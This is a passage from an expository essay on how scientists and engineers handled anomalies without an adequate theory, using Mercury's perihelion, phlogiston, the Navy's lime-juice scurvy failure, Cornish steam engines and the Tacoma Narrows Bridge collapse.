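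2. With a = 57.91 million km and e = 0.2056, a(1 − e²) is 55.46 million km.
3. Dividing the first length by the second gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arc seconds per orbit.
4. Mercury completes 415.2 orbits a century, which makes 42.98 arc seconds.

Nothing in the formula was chosen to fit Mercury. It also gives extra turns of 8.6 arc seconds for Venus and 3.8 for the earth, and astronomers have since confirmed both.

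In 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had tried an earlier version of his theory on Mercury, but it yielded only 18 arc seconds. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, report that Einstein kept quiet about the result and continued to work on the theory for two years. They call this perfectly rational, because a theory that explains less than half of a discrepancy is disappointing but not refuted. He later listed the 18 arc seconds among his reasons for giving that version up.

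### The Duhem problem

A failed prediction counts against a group of assumptions without showing which one is wrong. The baker had this difficulty with her flat dough, and the French physicist Pierre Duhem described it early in the twentieth century. For Uranus, the group included Newton's law, the calculations, the old observations and the belief that there were only seven planets. For burnt metals, it included the beliefs that metals lose phlogiston, that phlogiston has weight and that nothing else enters the metal.

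Duhem's own example was Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and many physicists took this to refute the particle theory. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted only the whole system of assumptions, and that physicists could have built another system on particles if they had thought it worth the effort. He relied on scientists' "good sense" to decide when to stop trying to save a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* doubts that this helps much, citing Neptune and Vulcan. Le Verrier had the same good sense when he correctly predicted Neptune in 1846 as when he wrongly proposed Vulcan in 1859.

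The size of an anomaly doesn't show whether the theory is wrong either. The predicted motion of the moon's perigee was wrong by half because of a fault in the mathematics. Newton's calculated speed for sound in air was about 15 per cent too low because he had not allowed for the warming of air as a sound wave compresses it. Neither error came from his mechanics. Mercury's discrepancy was only a tenth of an arc second per orbit, but his theory of gravitation could not account for it.

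The same problem arose for general relativity. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke measured the shape of the sun and concluded that it was flattened enough to turn Mercury's orbit by about 4 arc seconds a century under Newtonian gravity alone. If so, general relativity's agreement with the observed 43 arc seconds was a coincidence, and a rival theory that gave about 39 was better. Later measurements showed that the sun is much rounder than Dicke had concluded.

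### What could have separated the cases in advance

One test of a repair is whether it predicts anything besides the anomaly it was meant to remove. Lakatos used this test to distinguish progressive from degenerating programmes. Negative weight did badly on it, since its supporters could point to nothing except the weight gain they had invented it to explain. The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele did better, because his repair made a further prediction. He proposed that phlogiston joins with oxygen to form heat, which escapes through the glass. Since he held that phlogiston has weight, a sealed vessel should get lighter when something burns inside it. It does not, and by 1790 a German chemist could write that Scheele's theory had lost all support.

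Neptune also passes this test, but in 1860 Vulcan did too. Both were planets that observers could look for, and Vulcan had the stronger case because the same method had just led to Neptune. The difference appeared only when observers looked for Vulcan and didn't find it. After decades of failed searches, the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger attributed the anomaly in Mercury's motion to clouds of fine particles around the sun. This explanation satisfied Newcomb, but it left observers with much less to look for than a planet. An astronomer in 1910 could have noticed that the repairs had stopped leading to discoveries, but could not have inferred that the theory of gravity was wrong, since the cause might have been some other kind of matter that nobody had thought of.

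It is more useful to ask whether new results are reducing the number of explanations for an anomaly than to count the explanations. A count would have been misleading for Uranus, which had at least six before 1846, as many as a theory in serious trouble might have. As observations accumulated, astronomers ruled out the comet, the medium and the moon one after another, because none of them fit the positions recorded over more than a century. The phlogiston chemists also dropped some ideas, but each newly discovered gas led them to add more, and from 1784 the number of versions grew quickly. It is fair to ask the same question about the anomalies that interpretability researchers have listed for sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a neural network's activity into simpler parts.

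The best sign was whether people working separately arrived at the same answer. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, saw that Le Verrier's first position for the new planet was very close to one Adams had given him, and he got the Cambridge Observatory to start searching before Berlin did. Watson and Swift, by contrast, could not agree on where Vulcan was. Among the chemists, Henry Cavendish argued that the carbon dioxide Kirwan found in calces was an impurity from the fire or the air, and Lavoisier's allies later used some of the same objections against Kirwan. A chemist who followed that dispute in 1785 had good reason to think something was badly wrong with phlogiston, six years before Kirwan gave it up.

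Astronomers had no such warning with Mercury. The proposed explanations conflicted, as they had for Uranus, but everyone who did the calculation carefully got about the same discrepancy, and *The Response to Crisis* notes that nobody seriously questioned Newton's theory because of it. That was sensible, because most anomalies in a successful theory turn out to have some smaller cause. It is hard to say how many, since textbooks cover overthrown theories but usually leave out corrected tables. The astronomers of 1900 were also in a much safer position than the chemists of 1785, when Kirwan and Cavendish could not agree on what a calx contained. The astronomers did not know why Newton's theory failed, but they could say that it failed for Mercury by 43 arc seconds a century, and they could go on using it for eclipses and tides.

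## Scurvy: a cure that worked and was then lost

In 1800, naval surgeons could treat scurvy with lemon juice, which hardly ever failed, but they had no accepted explanation of why it worked. Scurvy makes the gums swell and bleed, darkens the legs, reopens old wounds and eventually kills. We now know that it comes from a lack of vitamin C. In the second half of the nineteenth century, the Royal Navy switched from lemon juice to another juice without realising that it was much weaker, and by 1900 some doctors doubted that such juices had ever worked.

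### Six remedies aboard the Salisbury

On 20 May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS Salisbury, picked out twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as alike as he could find. They lay in the same part of the ship and ate the same meals. He divided them into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy for a fortnight, except that the fruit ran out after six days. Lind, in *Of the prevention of the scurvy*, a chapter of the treatise he published in 1753, reported these results:

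| Daily remedy | Sour? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon | Yes | One man fit for duty in six days, the other well enough to nurse the rest |
| A quart of cider | Yes | Somewhat less weakness, better gums and appetite |
| Elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid) | Yes | Cleaner mouths from gargling, nothing else |
| Vinegar | Yes | No remarkable change |
| Sea water | No | No remarkable change |
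| Garlic and mustard paste, with barley water soured by tamarinds | Yes | No remarkable change |

Lind was lucky in his choice of remedies. Hughes (1975), in *James Lind and the cure of scurvy*, points out that Lind could have chosen six remedies that all contained vitamin C from a popular manual of the time by John Wesley. All twelve men would then almost certainly have recovered, and Lind would have learned very little about oranges.

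Lind decided that the main cause of scurvy was moisture in the air, with diet in second place. John Bachstrom, a Dutch-based physician, had argued in 1734 that the only cause was going without fresh vegetable food, and Lind disagreed with him at length. *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022) gives Lind's reasons. Ancient towns had held out for months under siege without vegetables, yet no ancient writer described scurvy there. Many people in the Scottish Highlands ate no greens for half the year and stayed well. Lind's trial takes up about three pages of his book, which has some 350.

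Lind also made the first harmful change to the remedy. Fresh fruit would not keep on a long voyage, so in *A Treatise of the Scurvy* he told surgeons to stand a basin of juice in nearly boiling water for several hours until it thickened to a syrup. He believed this put "the acid, and virtues of twelve dozen of lemons or oranges" into a quart bottle. The heat destroyed much of the vitamin but left the acid. Tröhler, in a commentary for the James Lind Library, finds it unsurprising that later observers detected no benefit from the syrup.

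James Cook's voyage of 1772 to 1775 made it even harder to tell which remedy worked. Nobody on it died of scurvy, but Cook had used fresh greens at every landfall, sauerkraut, an infusion of malt and some of the syrup, all at once. He credited the malt, which was cheap and stored well, and the president of the Royal Society agreed. In 1795, after a ship had sailed from England to Madras with a daily issue of lemon juice and no cases of scurvy, the physician Gilbert Blane persuaded the Admiralty to supply the juice to the whole fleet. Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* gives the ration as one ounce a day after two weeks at sea. The naval hospital at Haslar, which had admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780, admitted two in the five years from 1806 to 1810.

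### From lemons to limes

Most people who had an opinion about why the juice worked thought its acid cured scurvy. Kodicek (1969) traces the idea to the seventeenth century, when ships often carried vinegar or sulphuric acid as a substitute for juice. In 1800 the idea seemed to get strong support. The naval physician Thomas Trotter had treated scurvy with crystals of pure citric acid, and in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* he declared them equal to the freshest fruit. The crystals would have contained little or no vitamin C, so his patients probably got it from other food.

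Around 1860 the Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, mainly to favour British plantations, according to the blog Idle Words (2010). The change looked harmless because sailors had always called the lemon ration "lime juice" and botanists classed the two fruits as varieties of one species. Limes were also more acidic, so anyone who thought acid worked against scurvy would have expected them to work better.

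In *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons*, Chick, Hume, Skelton and colleagues (1918) tested both juices on animals and found that fresh lime juice had about a quarter of the strength of fresh lemon juice. A monkey that developed severe scurvy on a small daily dose of lime juice recovered on the same dose of lemon juice. By modern figures, an ounce of fresh lemon juice has about 12 milligrams of vitamin C, so the old ration supplied only slightly more than the 10 milligrams or so a day that is enough to prevent scurvy. An ounce of lime juice at a quarter of that strength supplies 3 milligrams. BBC's *James Lind* puts limes at half the strength of lemons, which still gives only 6.

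Suppliers left sailors' lime juice for long periods in settling tanks open to the air and pumped it through copper pipes, and both air and copper break down vitamin C. When Chick and her colleagues tested preserved lime juice, including official army and navy samples, they detected no protective effect.

Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had made voyages shorter. Healthy people on a deficient diet show no symptoms for four to eight months, and by then most crews had reached port and eaten fresh food. After 1860, therefore, a healthy crew was no evidence that the juice worked, since a crew drinking coloured water would have been just as healthy. The navy still counted each voyage without scurvy as a success for its juice ration.

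Scurvy did occur on long voyages under sail. In October 1875 the marine hospital in San Francisco admitted 22 men from the British ship Bremen, a former steamer converted to sail. Doering, a surgeon there, noted in the letter *Correspondence* that the law already required ships to carry lime juice and other preventives, and took the outbreak as proof that the country needed more legislation. Captains did neglect the ration, so this was a natural conclusion, but Doering did not consider whether the juice itself worked.

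### Nares and the tainted meat

That same year George Nares left England with two ships, the Alert and the Discovery, to try to reach the North Pole. He had plenty of lime juice. After the first Arctic winter he sent out sledging parties, and within five weeks half the men in one party had scurvy. A rescue party gave them lime juice, which had much less effect than usual. Some of the men who had stayed on board and taken lime juice every day also fell ill.

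This was an anomaly because nearly everyone in the navy believed that lime juice prevented scurvy. An earlier Arctic ship, the Investigator, had gone more than two years without serious trouble, and the Admiralty's commission of inquiry could not explain the difference. The Investigator had carried lemon juice, but there were other possible explanations. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* (1859), a notice of a book by the ship's surgeon, had credited the crew's health to hygienic measures that included dry decks, flannel next to the skin and cheerfulness.

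Nares's failure made doctors more willing to consider other causes of scurvy, and they had already proposed several. Robert Christison, one of Scotland's most eminent physicians, had argued in 1847 that scurvy came from a lack of protein. Critics soon produced cases in which milk, his proposed remedy, did not help. In 1864 an army surgeon revived the protein theory, though he admitted he had done no research on it (Oliver, in *Scurvy*). Others blamed too much salt, too little potassium, or infection.

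The most harmful theory was that tainted meat caused scurvy. Its best evidence came from an expedition to Franz Josef Land in 1894 to 1897. The men living on land ate fresh polar bear and stayed healthy without lime juice. The ship's crew disliked bear and ate tinned and salted meat. They got scurvy, and two of them died, even though the expedition's doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, watched each man swallow lime juice daily. Koettlitz had noticed that the preserved meat sometimes smelled bad, and he concluded that the scurvy came from poisons that bacteria had produced in it, which doctors called ptomaines, and that "the benefit of the so-called 'antiscorbutics' is a delusion".

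Part of Koettlitz's reasoning was good. He had seen lime juice fail, and researchers had recently found that bacteria caused several other diseases. But fresh meat differs from old tinned meat in at least two ways. It has less poison, if there is any, and more of whatever decays or cooks away. His observations therefore fit a poison and a deficiency equally well.

Other evidence could have distinguished between them. In the eighteenth century scurvy had broken out among French prisoners in Kent who were eating fresh meat and bread. From the late 1870s doctors also described scurvy in infants, many of them from wealthy families, who drank heated cow's milk. If bacteria in food caused the disease, heating should have protected these children. Chick reports that infantile scurvy became more common as methods of sterilising milk improved, and that fruit juice cured it. Supporters of the tainted-meat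 theory could explain why citrus worked by saying that its acid destroyed the poison, but it is much harder to see how they could have explained why infants fed heated milk got scurvy.

Robert Falcon Scott took Koettlitz to the Antarctic as his senior doctor in 1901. The medical staff examined every tin of food before the cook served it, but scurvy still broke out while Scott was away. One of his officers, Albert Armitage, consulted the doctors, began serving more bottled fruit and regular fresh meat, and made the cook do better. When Scott returned, he had the bilges disinfected and the bedding aired, and sent men out to kill more seals. Koettlitz grew cress under a skylight. The men recovered, but as on Cook's voyage, too many things had changed at once for anyone to know why. Scott decided that the tins must have held traces of poison too small to see or smell. In Lakatos's terms this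 was a degenerating move, because the explanation predicted nothing new.

It also led him to replace preserved meat, which he no longer trusted, with seal on sledge journeys. He had the seal boiled repeatedly to make it lighter. This made sense if the danger was a poison in tins. But boiling destroyed the vitamin C, and on the southern journey that began in November 1902, Scott and both of his companions developed scurvy.

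### Guinea pigs

Two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, found a way to study scurvy in animals in 1907. They were investigating a disease among Norwegian sailors that doctors called ship beriberi. When they fed guinea pigs only grain, the animals lost weight, their teeth loosened and they bled internally, much as people do in scurvy. Fresh cabbage, carrots, dandelion leaves or fruit juice prevented this, but dried vegetables were much less effective. Guinea pigs were a lucky choice, because most mammals, including rats and dogs, make their own vitamin C and would have stayed healthy on the same grain.

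Researchers could now measure the unknown substance, although nobody had isolated it. During the First World War, Harriette Chick and others at the Lister Institute in London gave groups of guinea pigs graded doses of different foods to find the smallest dose that prevented scurvy. The animals needed 1.5 grams a day of raw cabbage, 1.5 to 2.5 of lemon juice, or about 20 millilitres of carrot juice. Cabbage lost about 90 per cent of its power to prevent scurvy when heated for an hour at 70 to 80 degrees Celsius.

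Holst and Frølich also found out why the acid theory had been so persuasive. The protective substance lasted better in sorrel and fruit juice than in other vegetables, and they correctly attributed this to acidity. Sour foods did tend to be good remedies because acid helps preserve the vitamin, although acid itself does not cure scurvy.

Not everyone accepted the result. In 1917 Elmer McCollum, the leading American nutrition scientist, announced that guinea pigs got scurvy from constipation and that orange juice worked as a laxative. The matter was fully settled only after chemists had isolated the substance. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated it in 1928 from adrenal glands and citrus fruit without knowing what it was, and in 1932 he showed that it cured scurvy in guinea pigs. Charles King identified it in the United States at almost the same time.

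### Could anyone have run the test in 1860?

If researchers don't know which ingredient makes a cure effective, they can't tell a safe substitution from a harmful one. The navy's suppliers changed the fruit, the tanks and the pipes, and nobody had grounds for judging which changes mattered. Practice can still advance safely without this knowledge if failures show up soon after each change, as they often did with steam engines. With scurvy, failures took many months to appear, and on most ships they never did.

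One remedy for this is a substitution test. Name the ingredient that supposedly does the work. Then try something that has the ingredient and little else in common with the original, and something that lacks the ingredient but ought to fail without it. If the first does not work, or the second does, the field has named the wrong ingredient. (Developers could ask the same of the methods they use to train AI models.)

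By 1860, there was already published evidence that acidic remedies could fail against scurvy and that a plant not valued for its sourness could cure it. Vinegar, sulphuric acid and tamarinds had all failed in Lind's trial. Bachstrom had described a sailor, too weak to walk, whose shipmates left him ashore in Greenland to die and who recovered by grazing on scurvy-grass, a relative of the cabbage. An official who reread Lind's treatise before signing the contract for limes would have had good reason to doubt that more acid meant more protection. By 1894, even a column for nurses, Hart's in *The Hospital Nursing Supplement*, stated that the salts and acids of vegetables were not enough to prevent scurvy.

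Doctors could also have run a cruder test, which needed no idea about ingredients, by giving some patients the old juice and others the new. Animals would not have helped. *Items* (1868) records that experimenters of the 1860s worked on frogs and dogs, and nobody yet knew that guinea pigs could get scurvy. But there were plenty of human patients. The navy had few, but a reviewer of *Observations on Scurvy, Especially with Reference to Its Pathological Anatomy* complained in 1845 that the disease was still frequent on merchant ships and appeared in prisons. Scurvy takes months to develop but lemon juice cures it within days, so a doctor at a seamen's hospital could have had an answer in a week or two.

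A doctor testing lime juice would have had to keep the men from other fresh food, as Lind did at Haslar when he tried malt on 130 patients. Otherwise they might have recovered by getting the vitamin elsewhere, as Trotter's patients did when he gave them citric acid. The doctor would also have had to use lime juice from the ship's stores, in the ordinary dose, because a large glass of freshly squeezed juice might well have cured them. Keeping vegetables from sick men for long would have been hard to justify, but he could have switched anyone who had not improved after a week to lemon juice, much as Chick and her colleagues did with their monkey.

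*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* attributes the long dispute over citrus to the lack of an explanation for why it worked. An explanation would have helped, especially with the copper pipes, which no one would have thought to suspect. But the problem with the switch to limes could have been found just by comparing the two juices, which any large port could have done in 1860. The navy saw no reason to compare them because the new juice had the same name as the old one and tasted sourer, so it did not seem like a different remedy. Alice Henderson Smith, one of Chick's co-authors, worked out what had happened some forty years after Nares came home, by going through the Admiralty's records to see which fruit each expedition had carried.

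## Steam engines and suspension bridges: building without an adequate theory

The navy used weak lime juice for decades before anyone had reason to doubt it. Cornish mine engineers of the same century learned within a month or so whether a change to a steam engine had helped, and they more than quadrupled their engines' efficiency without an adequate theory of how heat produces work. Bridge engineers in the 1930s had a theory with sound mathematics, but a bridge they built with its help collapsed in a moderate gale.

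### Engines that exceeded the supposed limit

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful steam pump in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and outside air pressure drove the piston into the vacuum. The next steam to enter lost much of its heat to the cold cylinder. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, which let the cylinder stay hot.

Engineers compared engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal. A bushel weighed about 94 pounds and releases roughly a billion foot-pounds of energy when it burns, so a duty of 10 million means that about 1 per cent of the energy went into lifting water. The approximate figures are:

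| Engine | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's type, mid-eighteenth century | 5 | 0.5% |
| The same type as improved by John Smeaton, 1770s | 10 | 1% |
| Watt's type, late eighteenth century | 20 | 2% |
| Best Cornish engines, about 1840 | 90 | 9% |

Cornish mines needed constant pumping, and their coal was expensive because it came by sea from Wales. From 1811 the mine owners paid for a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed the design of each pumping engine and its duty, the work it did per bushel of coal. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, explains why owners and engineers shared this information. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved anywhere in the county. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, so good engineers wanted everyone to see their results. An engineer could start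 from the best existing design, make a small change and check the next few reports to see whether it helped.

The largest gains came from using steam at higher pressure and letting it expand. The engineer closed the inlet valve partway through the stroke, and the steam already in the cylinder kept pushing the piston. If steam obeys Boyle's law, letting it expand to r times its volume multiplies the work it does by 1 + ln r, or about 2.4 when r is 4. Watt had patented this use of expansion in 1782, but his low-pressure steam pushed only weakly once it had expanded. The formula omits the heat needed to make the steam, so nobody could use it to calculate how much coal a mine would save.

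Many engineers elsewhere refused to believe the Cornish figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, about half what the best Cornish engines were achieving. He wrote that the Cornish claims surpassed "the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". His calculation relied on the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid that nothing can create or destroy.

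### What Carnot added

The French military engineer Sadi Carnot had published a better analysis in 1824, but it had little influence until William Thomson and Rudolf Clausius took it up around 1850. By then progress in Cornwall was already slowing. Carnot accepted the caloric theory too, but his main argument does not depend on it:

1. Imagine an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from a cold place to a hot one.
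2. Suppose that some other engine gets more work out of the same heat, between the same two temperatures.
3. Use the second engine to drive the first one backwards. The first returns all the heat to the boiler, and some work is left over.
4. The pair would then produce work for ever without burning fuel. Since this is impossible, no engine can do better than the ideal one.

The limit therefore depends only on the two temperatures. In its later form, the largest possible share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

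1 − Tc/Th,

where Th is the temperature of the steam and Tc that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150°C (423 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), this is 1 − 313/423, or about 26 per cent.

A Cornish engineer could tell from the *Reporter* that his engine did better than his neighbour's, but not how far either was from the best possible. With Carnot's formula he would have known that an engine at 9 per cent had plenty of room to improve, and that hotter steam would raise the limit itself. Inventors had also tried alcohol and ether vapour in place of steam, but Carnot's argument implies that changing the fluid cannot raise the limit. Engineers could also apply the argument to engines not yet built, and Rudolf Diesel started from it when he designed his in the 1890s.

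### Boilers

Trial and error improved safety much less. An engine's duty reflected how much coal it burned, but not whether its boiler was about to burst. Water at 150°C stays liquid only under pressure. If the boiler splits, about 9 per cent of the water turns to steam almost at once, so every litre of water produces about 150 litres of steam. In 1803 a boiler built by the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick exploded at Greenwich and killed four men. In 1865 the boilers of the Mississippi steamboat Sultana exploded, and more than a thousand people died.

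The engineer William Fairbairn proposed registers of boilers and engines, modelled on the Cornish ones, when he gave evidence about an explosion at Stockport in 1851. Steam users in Manchester founded an association to keep such registers in 1855, but Nuvolari reports that only a small proportion of the city's steam users joined.

### The deflection theory

In a suspension bridge, cables hang between two towers and hold up the deck. A heavy load pulls the cables out of shape, so the deck dips under the load and rises elsewhere. Nineteenth-century engineers limited this movement with a stiffening truss, a deep framework running along the deck. They calculated its size as if the cables kept their shape when loaded, which meant the truss had to resist most of the bending.

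The Austrian engineer Josef Melan allowed for the movement of the cables in his deflection theory, and Leon Moisseiff applied it to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909. The bending moment at any point in the truss is

M = M₀ − hy − (H + h)v.

Here M₀ is the moment that the load would cause in a simple beam, y is how far the cable hangs below its ends, H is the horizontal pull in the cables due to the bridge's own weight, h is the extra pull due to the load, and v is how far the deck sinks. The older method leaves out the last term. In long, heavy bridges H is large, so the cables are hard to pull out of shape and the truss has to resist less bending.

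The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State weighed 5,700 pounds per foot and had a main span of 2,800 feet, with cables that sagged by 232 feet. The horizontal tension in the cables, H, is the weight per foot times the square of the span, divided by eight times the sag, which comes to about 24 million pounds. Even without a truss, traffic weighing 1,000 pounds per foot on one half of the span would push the deck down by less than five feet at the quarter point, so by this calculation most of the steel in a deep truss was unnecessary.

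The calculation is correct, and engineers still use the theory, but it covers only loads at rest. According to *1940 Narrows Bridge*, a history by the Washington State Department of Transportation, designers treated wind as a force that could push a bridge sideways. The formula has no term for a force that depends on how fast the deck is moving.

The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had designed a bridge with a 25-foot truss, at an estimated cost of $11 million. The federal agency that was helping to pay for it required the state to consult Moisseiff, who replaced the truss with solid steel girders 8 feet deep. The bridge cost $6.4 million. WSDOT gives these dimensions, in feet:

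| Bridge | Main span | Depth of truss or girder | Width | Depth to span | Width to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 90 | 1:168 | 1:47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 74 | 1:209 | 1:31 |
| Eldridge's design for Tacoma | 2,600 | 25 | 39 | 1:104 | 1:67 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 39 | 1:350 | 1:72 |

Three engineers reviewed Moisseiff's design in August 1938. They noticed that its width ratio was without precedent but thought it should give "no concern" (Griggs, 2022, *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). They wrote that the deflection theory had proved beyond doubt that a narrow bridge was limited only by how far it could sway sideways before drivers became uncomfortable. They added that the span could be considerably longer at the same width. They had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, and they trusted Moisseiff's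 reputation. Another consultant, who said he was not qualified to check the design of such a long span, advised the state to consider a wider bridge, but the state kept Moisseiff's width.

### The collapse

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rose and fell in waves even while workers were building it. After the bridge opened in July 1940, drivers sometimes saw the car ahead disappear behind a wave, and people called the bridge Galloping Gertie. On the morning of 7 November the wind reached 42 miles an hour, and the deck was rising and falling about 37 times a minute. Shortly after ten o'clock a band holding one of the cables slipped at the middle of the span, and the deck began to twist, tilting up to 45 degrees each way about 12 times a minute. A 600-foot section fell at 11:02, and most of the remaining centre span followed minutes later. No people died, but a dog in an abandoned car did.

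According to STRUCTURE magazine, the designers had allowed for winds of 120 miles an hour. The pressure of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so a wind of 42 miles an hour pushes only about an eighth as hard. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), a report to the federal government, concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, but that criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones (conclusions reprinted in Griggs, 2022).

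MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* gives a simple model of the twisting. Let θ be the angle of the deck. Then

θ″ + (b − a₁)θ′ + ω²θ = 0,

where θ′ is the speed of the twisting, θ″ is its acceleration, and ω sets the natural rate at which the deck twists to and fro. The bridge's own damping, b, takes energy out of the motion. The wind's contribution, a₁, depends on the wind speed. The size of the swings changes over time in proportion to

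e^((a₁ − b)t/2).

In a light wind a₁ is negative, and the air reduces the deck's twisting. As the wind rises, a₁ becomes positive, and the air pushes the deck in the direction it is already turning. Once a₁ exceeds b, each twist is larger than the last. For the Tacoma bridge this happened at a wind speed of about 40 miles an hour. If a₁ exceeded b by only 0.02 per second, the twisting would double in size every 69 seconds, or about 14 cycles. Engineers call this self-excited oscillation, because the force driving the deck depends on the deck's own motion.

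### Why it was not resonance

Resonance occurs when an outside force pushes in time with an object's natural rhythm, as a parent pushes a child on a swing. The wind was not gusting in time with the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, but many people learned in school that the bridge fell because of resonance. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, trace this explanation to a newspaper article published two days after the collapse. Physics textbooks later repeated it.

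A better version of the explanation relies on vortices, the swirls of air that break away at regular intervals behind a blunt object. For a girder D feet deep in a wind of U feet per second, they break away about 0.11 × U/D times a second. With U = 61.6 and D = 8, this gives 0.85 times a second, but the deck was twisting only 0.2 times a second. K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan pointed out this mismatch in 1991, in an article on how physics textbooks explained the collapse. They also argued that the wind amplified the twisting more as the wind speed rose, whereas resonance would have peaked at one speed and then faded.

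Vortices may well have caused the vertical waves in the months before the collapse, and engineers still disagree about why the motion changed from waves to twisting. But resonance makes the collapse look like bad luck, because the wind had to push at the right frequency. If Billah and Scanlan are right, any wind above a certain speed would have been enough.

### What engineers could have noticed

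Between 1818 and 1889, wind destroyed or seriously damaged ten suspension bridges. John Roebling studied such failures before he designed his own bridges, including the Brooklyn Bridge, and added trusses and diagonal stay cables to steady the decks. These worked so well that later engineers stopped thinking about the danger and left out the trusses and stays. According to WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, leading designers in the 1930s believed that heavy traffic and poor workmanship had caused the early failures. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed the old cases and wrote that engineers had "simply forgotten" them.

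Engineers also had newer warnings. The deck of the Golden Gate Bridge rippled slightly in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge between New York State and Ontario oscillated dangerously. Moisseiff told the Tacoma authorities that two other bridges he had worked on moved in the same way, though less. Engineers added stay cables to several bridges without knowing what the stays had to prevent, and as Henry Petroski notes in American Scientist (2004), they couldn't agree on whether the stays should run from the tops of the towers down to the deck or from the bottoms of the towers up to the main cables.

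At Tacoma the deck sometimes moved by four feet in a breeze of 3 or 4 miles an hour, and at other times stayed still in winds of up to 35. This did not fit the idea of wind as a steady push that grows with speed. The federal field engineer refused to approve the bridge, but his superiors overruled him. Eldridge had opposed Moisseiff's changes, yet he told a newspaper that the bouncing was harmless, because the designers had allowed the deck to rise and fall by ten feet or more as the temperature changed. But an allowance for slow seasonal movement was little evidence that fast movement driven by the wind was safe.

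The missing theory partly existed in other fields. In 1932 J. P. Den Hartog explained how a steady wind can make ice-covered power lines leap up and down, and by the late 1930s aircraft engineers had equations for the flutter of thin wings. Scanlan (2002) points out in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* that those equations do not fit a blunt bridge deck. The method of testing does carry over, though. For the 1941 report, a Caltech professor put a model of a deck section in a wind tunnel, let it twist, and measured how the wind changed its damping. A similar test in 1938 would probably have shown the problem before anyone ordered the steel.

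An engineer in 1938 could not have concluded from this evidence that the bridge was going to fall. The Golden Gate and the Bronx-Whitestone are still standing. But the evidence was more than enough to justify building a model.

### A failure every thirty years?

In 1977, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They argued that in a series of major bridge failures, engineers had extended an accepted design until an effect that had not mattered in smaller bridges caused a failure. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* lists these failures: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and two steel box-girder bridges around 1970. They occurred 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that each generation of engineers forgot the limits of the methods it had inherited, but they offered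 the timing only as "a point for discussion".

The regularity depends on which failures we count. If we fix the first and last dates and scatter the other three at random between them, the chance that no gap is shorter than 28 years is (11/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400. But this assumes that someone chose the five cases without regard to their dates, from a list that everyone would agree on. Wind also destroyed the Wheeling suspension bridge in 1854 and the Niagara-Clifton bridge in 1889, each the longest span in the world when it opened. If we add these two, the gaps become 7, 25, 10, 18, 33 and 30 years.

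The pattern has also failed its first test. In 1993 Petroski used it to suggest that a major bridge, most likely a cable-stayed one, would fail around 2000, but none did. He later argued that two footbridges fitted the cycle, one in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which the authorities closed in 1999 and 2000 because they swayed so much under pedestrians. Lakatos would have called this argument a degenerating move, since neither bridge collapsed or was cable-stayed.

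The claim about stretched designs is more plausible, though not all five cases support it. The Dee Bridge does, since it was the longest of its type, and the government inspector, who disliked the design, virtually admitted that he had passed it because so many similar bridges seemed to work. But according to American Scientist, no single span of the Tay Bridge went beyond what engineers had already built. Firth's *Learning from history* describes box girders as still "relatively new technology" in 1970, so engineers had hardly had a generation to forget their limits. The study also started from accidents, so it missed stretched designs that worked, such as the George Washington Bridge, which nearly doubled the record span in 1931 and still carries traffic.

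Effects can grow out of proportion to size. According to the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2006), Galileo told stories of ships and obelisks that broke up after their builders scaled them up from smaller ones that worked. If every dimension of a column doubles, its weight grows eightfold but its cross-section only fourfold, so the stress at its base doubles.

### Why engines were safer to improve by trial and error

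Exceeding the tested range is a useful warning sign, but only if engineers measure the right quantity. Tacoma Narrows had only the third-longest suspension span in the world, so its length was well within experience. Its ratio of depth to span was far outside, at 1:350 compared with 1:209 for the Bronx-Whitestone. Without a theory of wind, engineers could not know which ratio would matter, but they could have listed all of them and tested a model whenever one went beyond anything already built. This would have produced many false alarms, but a model costs very little compared with a bridge.

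The reviewers noticed the unprecedented width but used the deflection theory to dismiss it. Palmer had made a similar mistake when he used the caloric theory to reject the Cornish duty figures. Lancashire mill owners wasted some coal because of his error, but the engines in Cornwall kept running.

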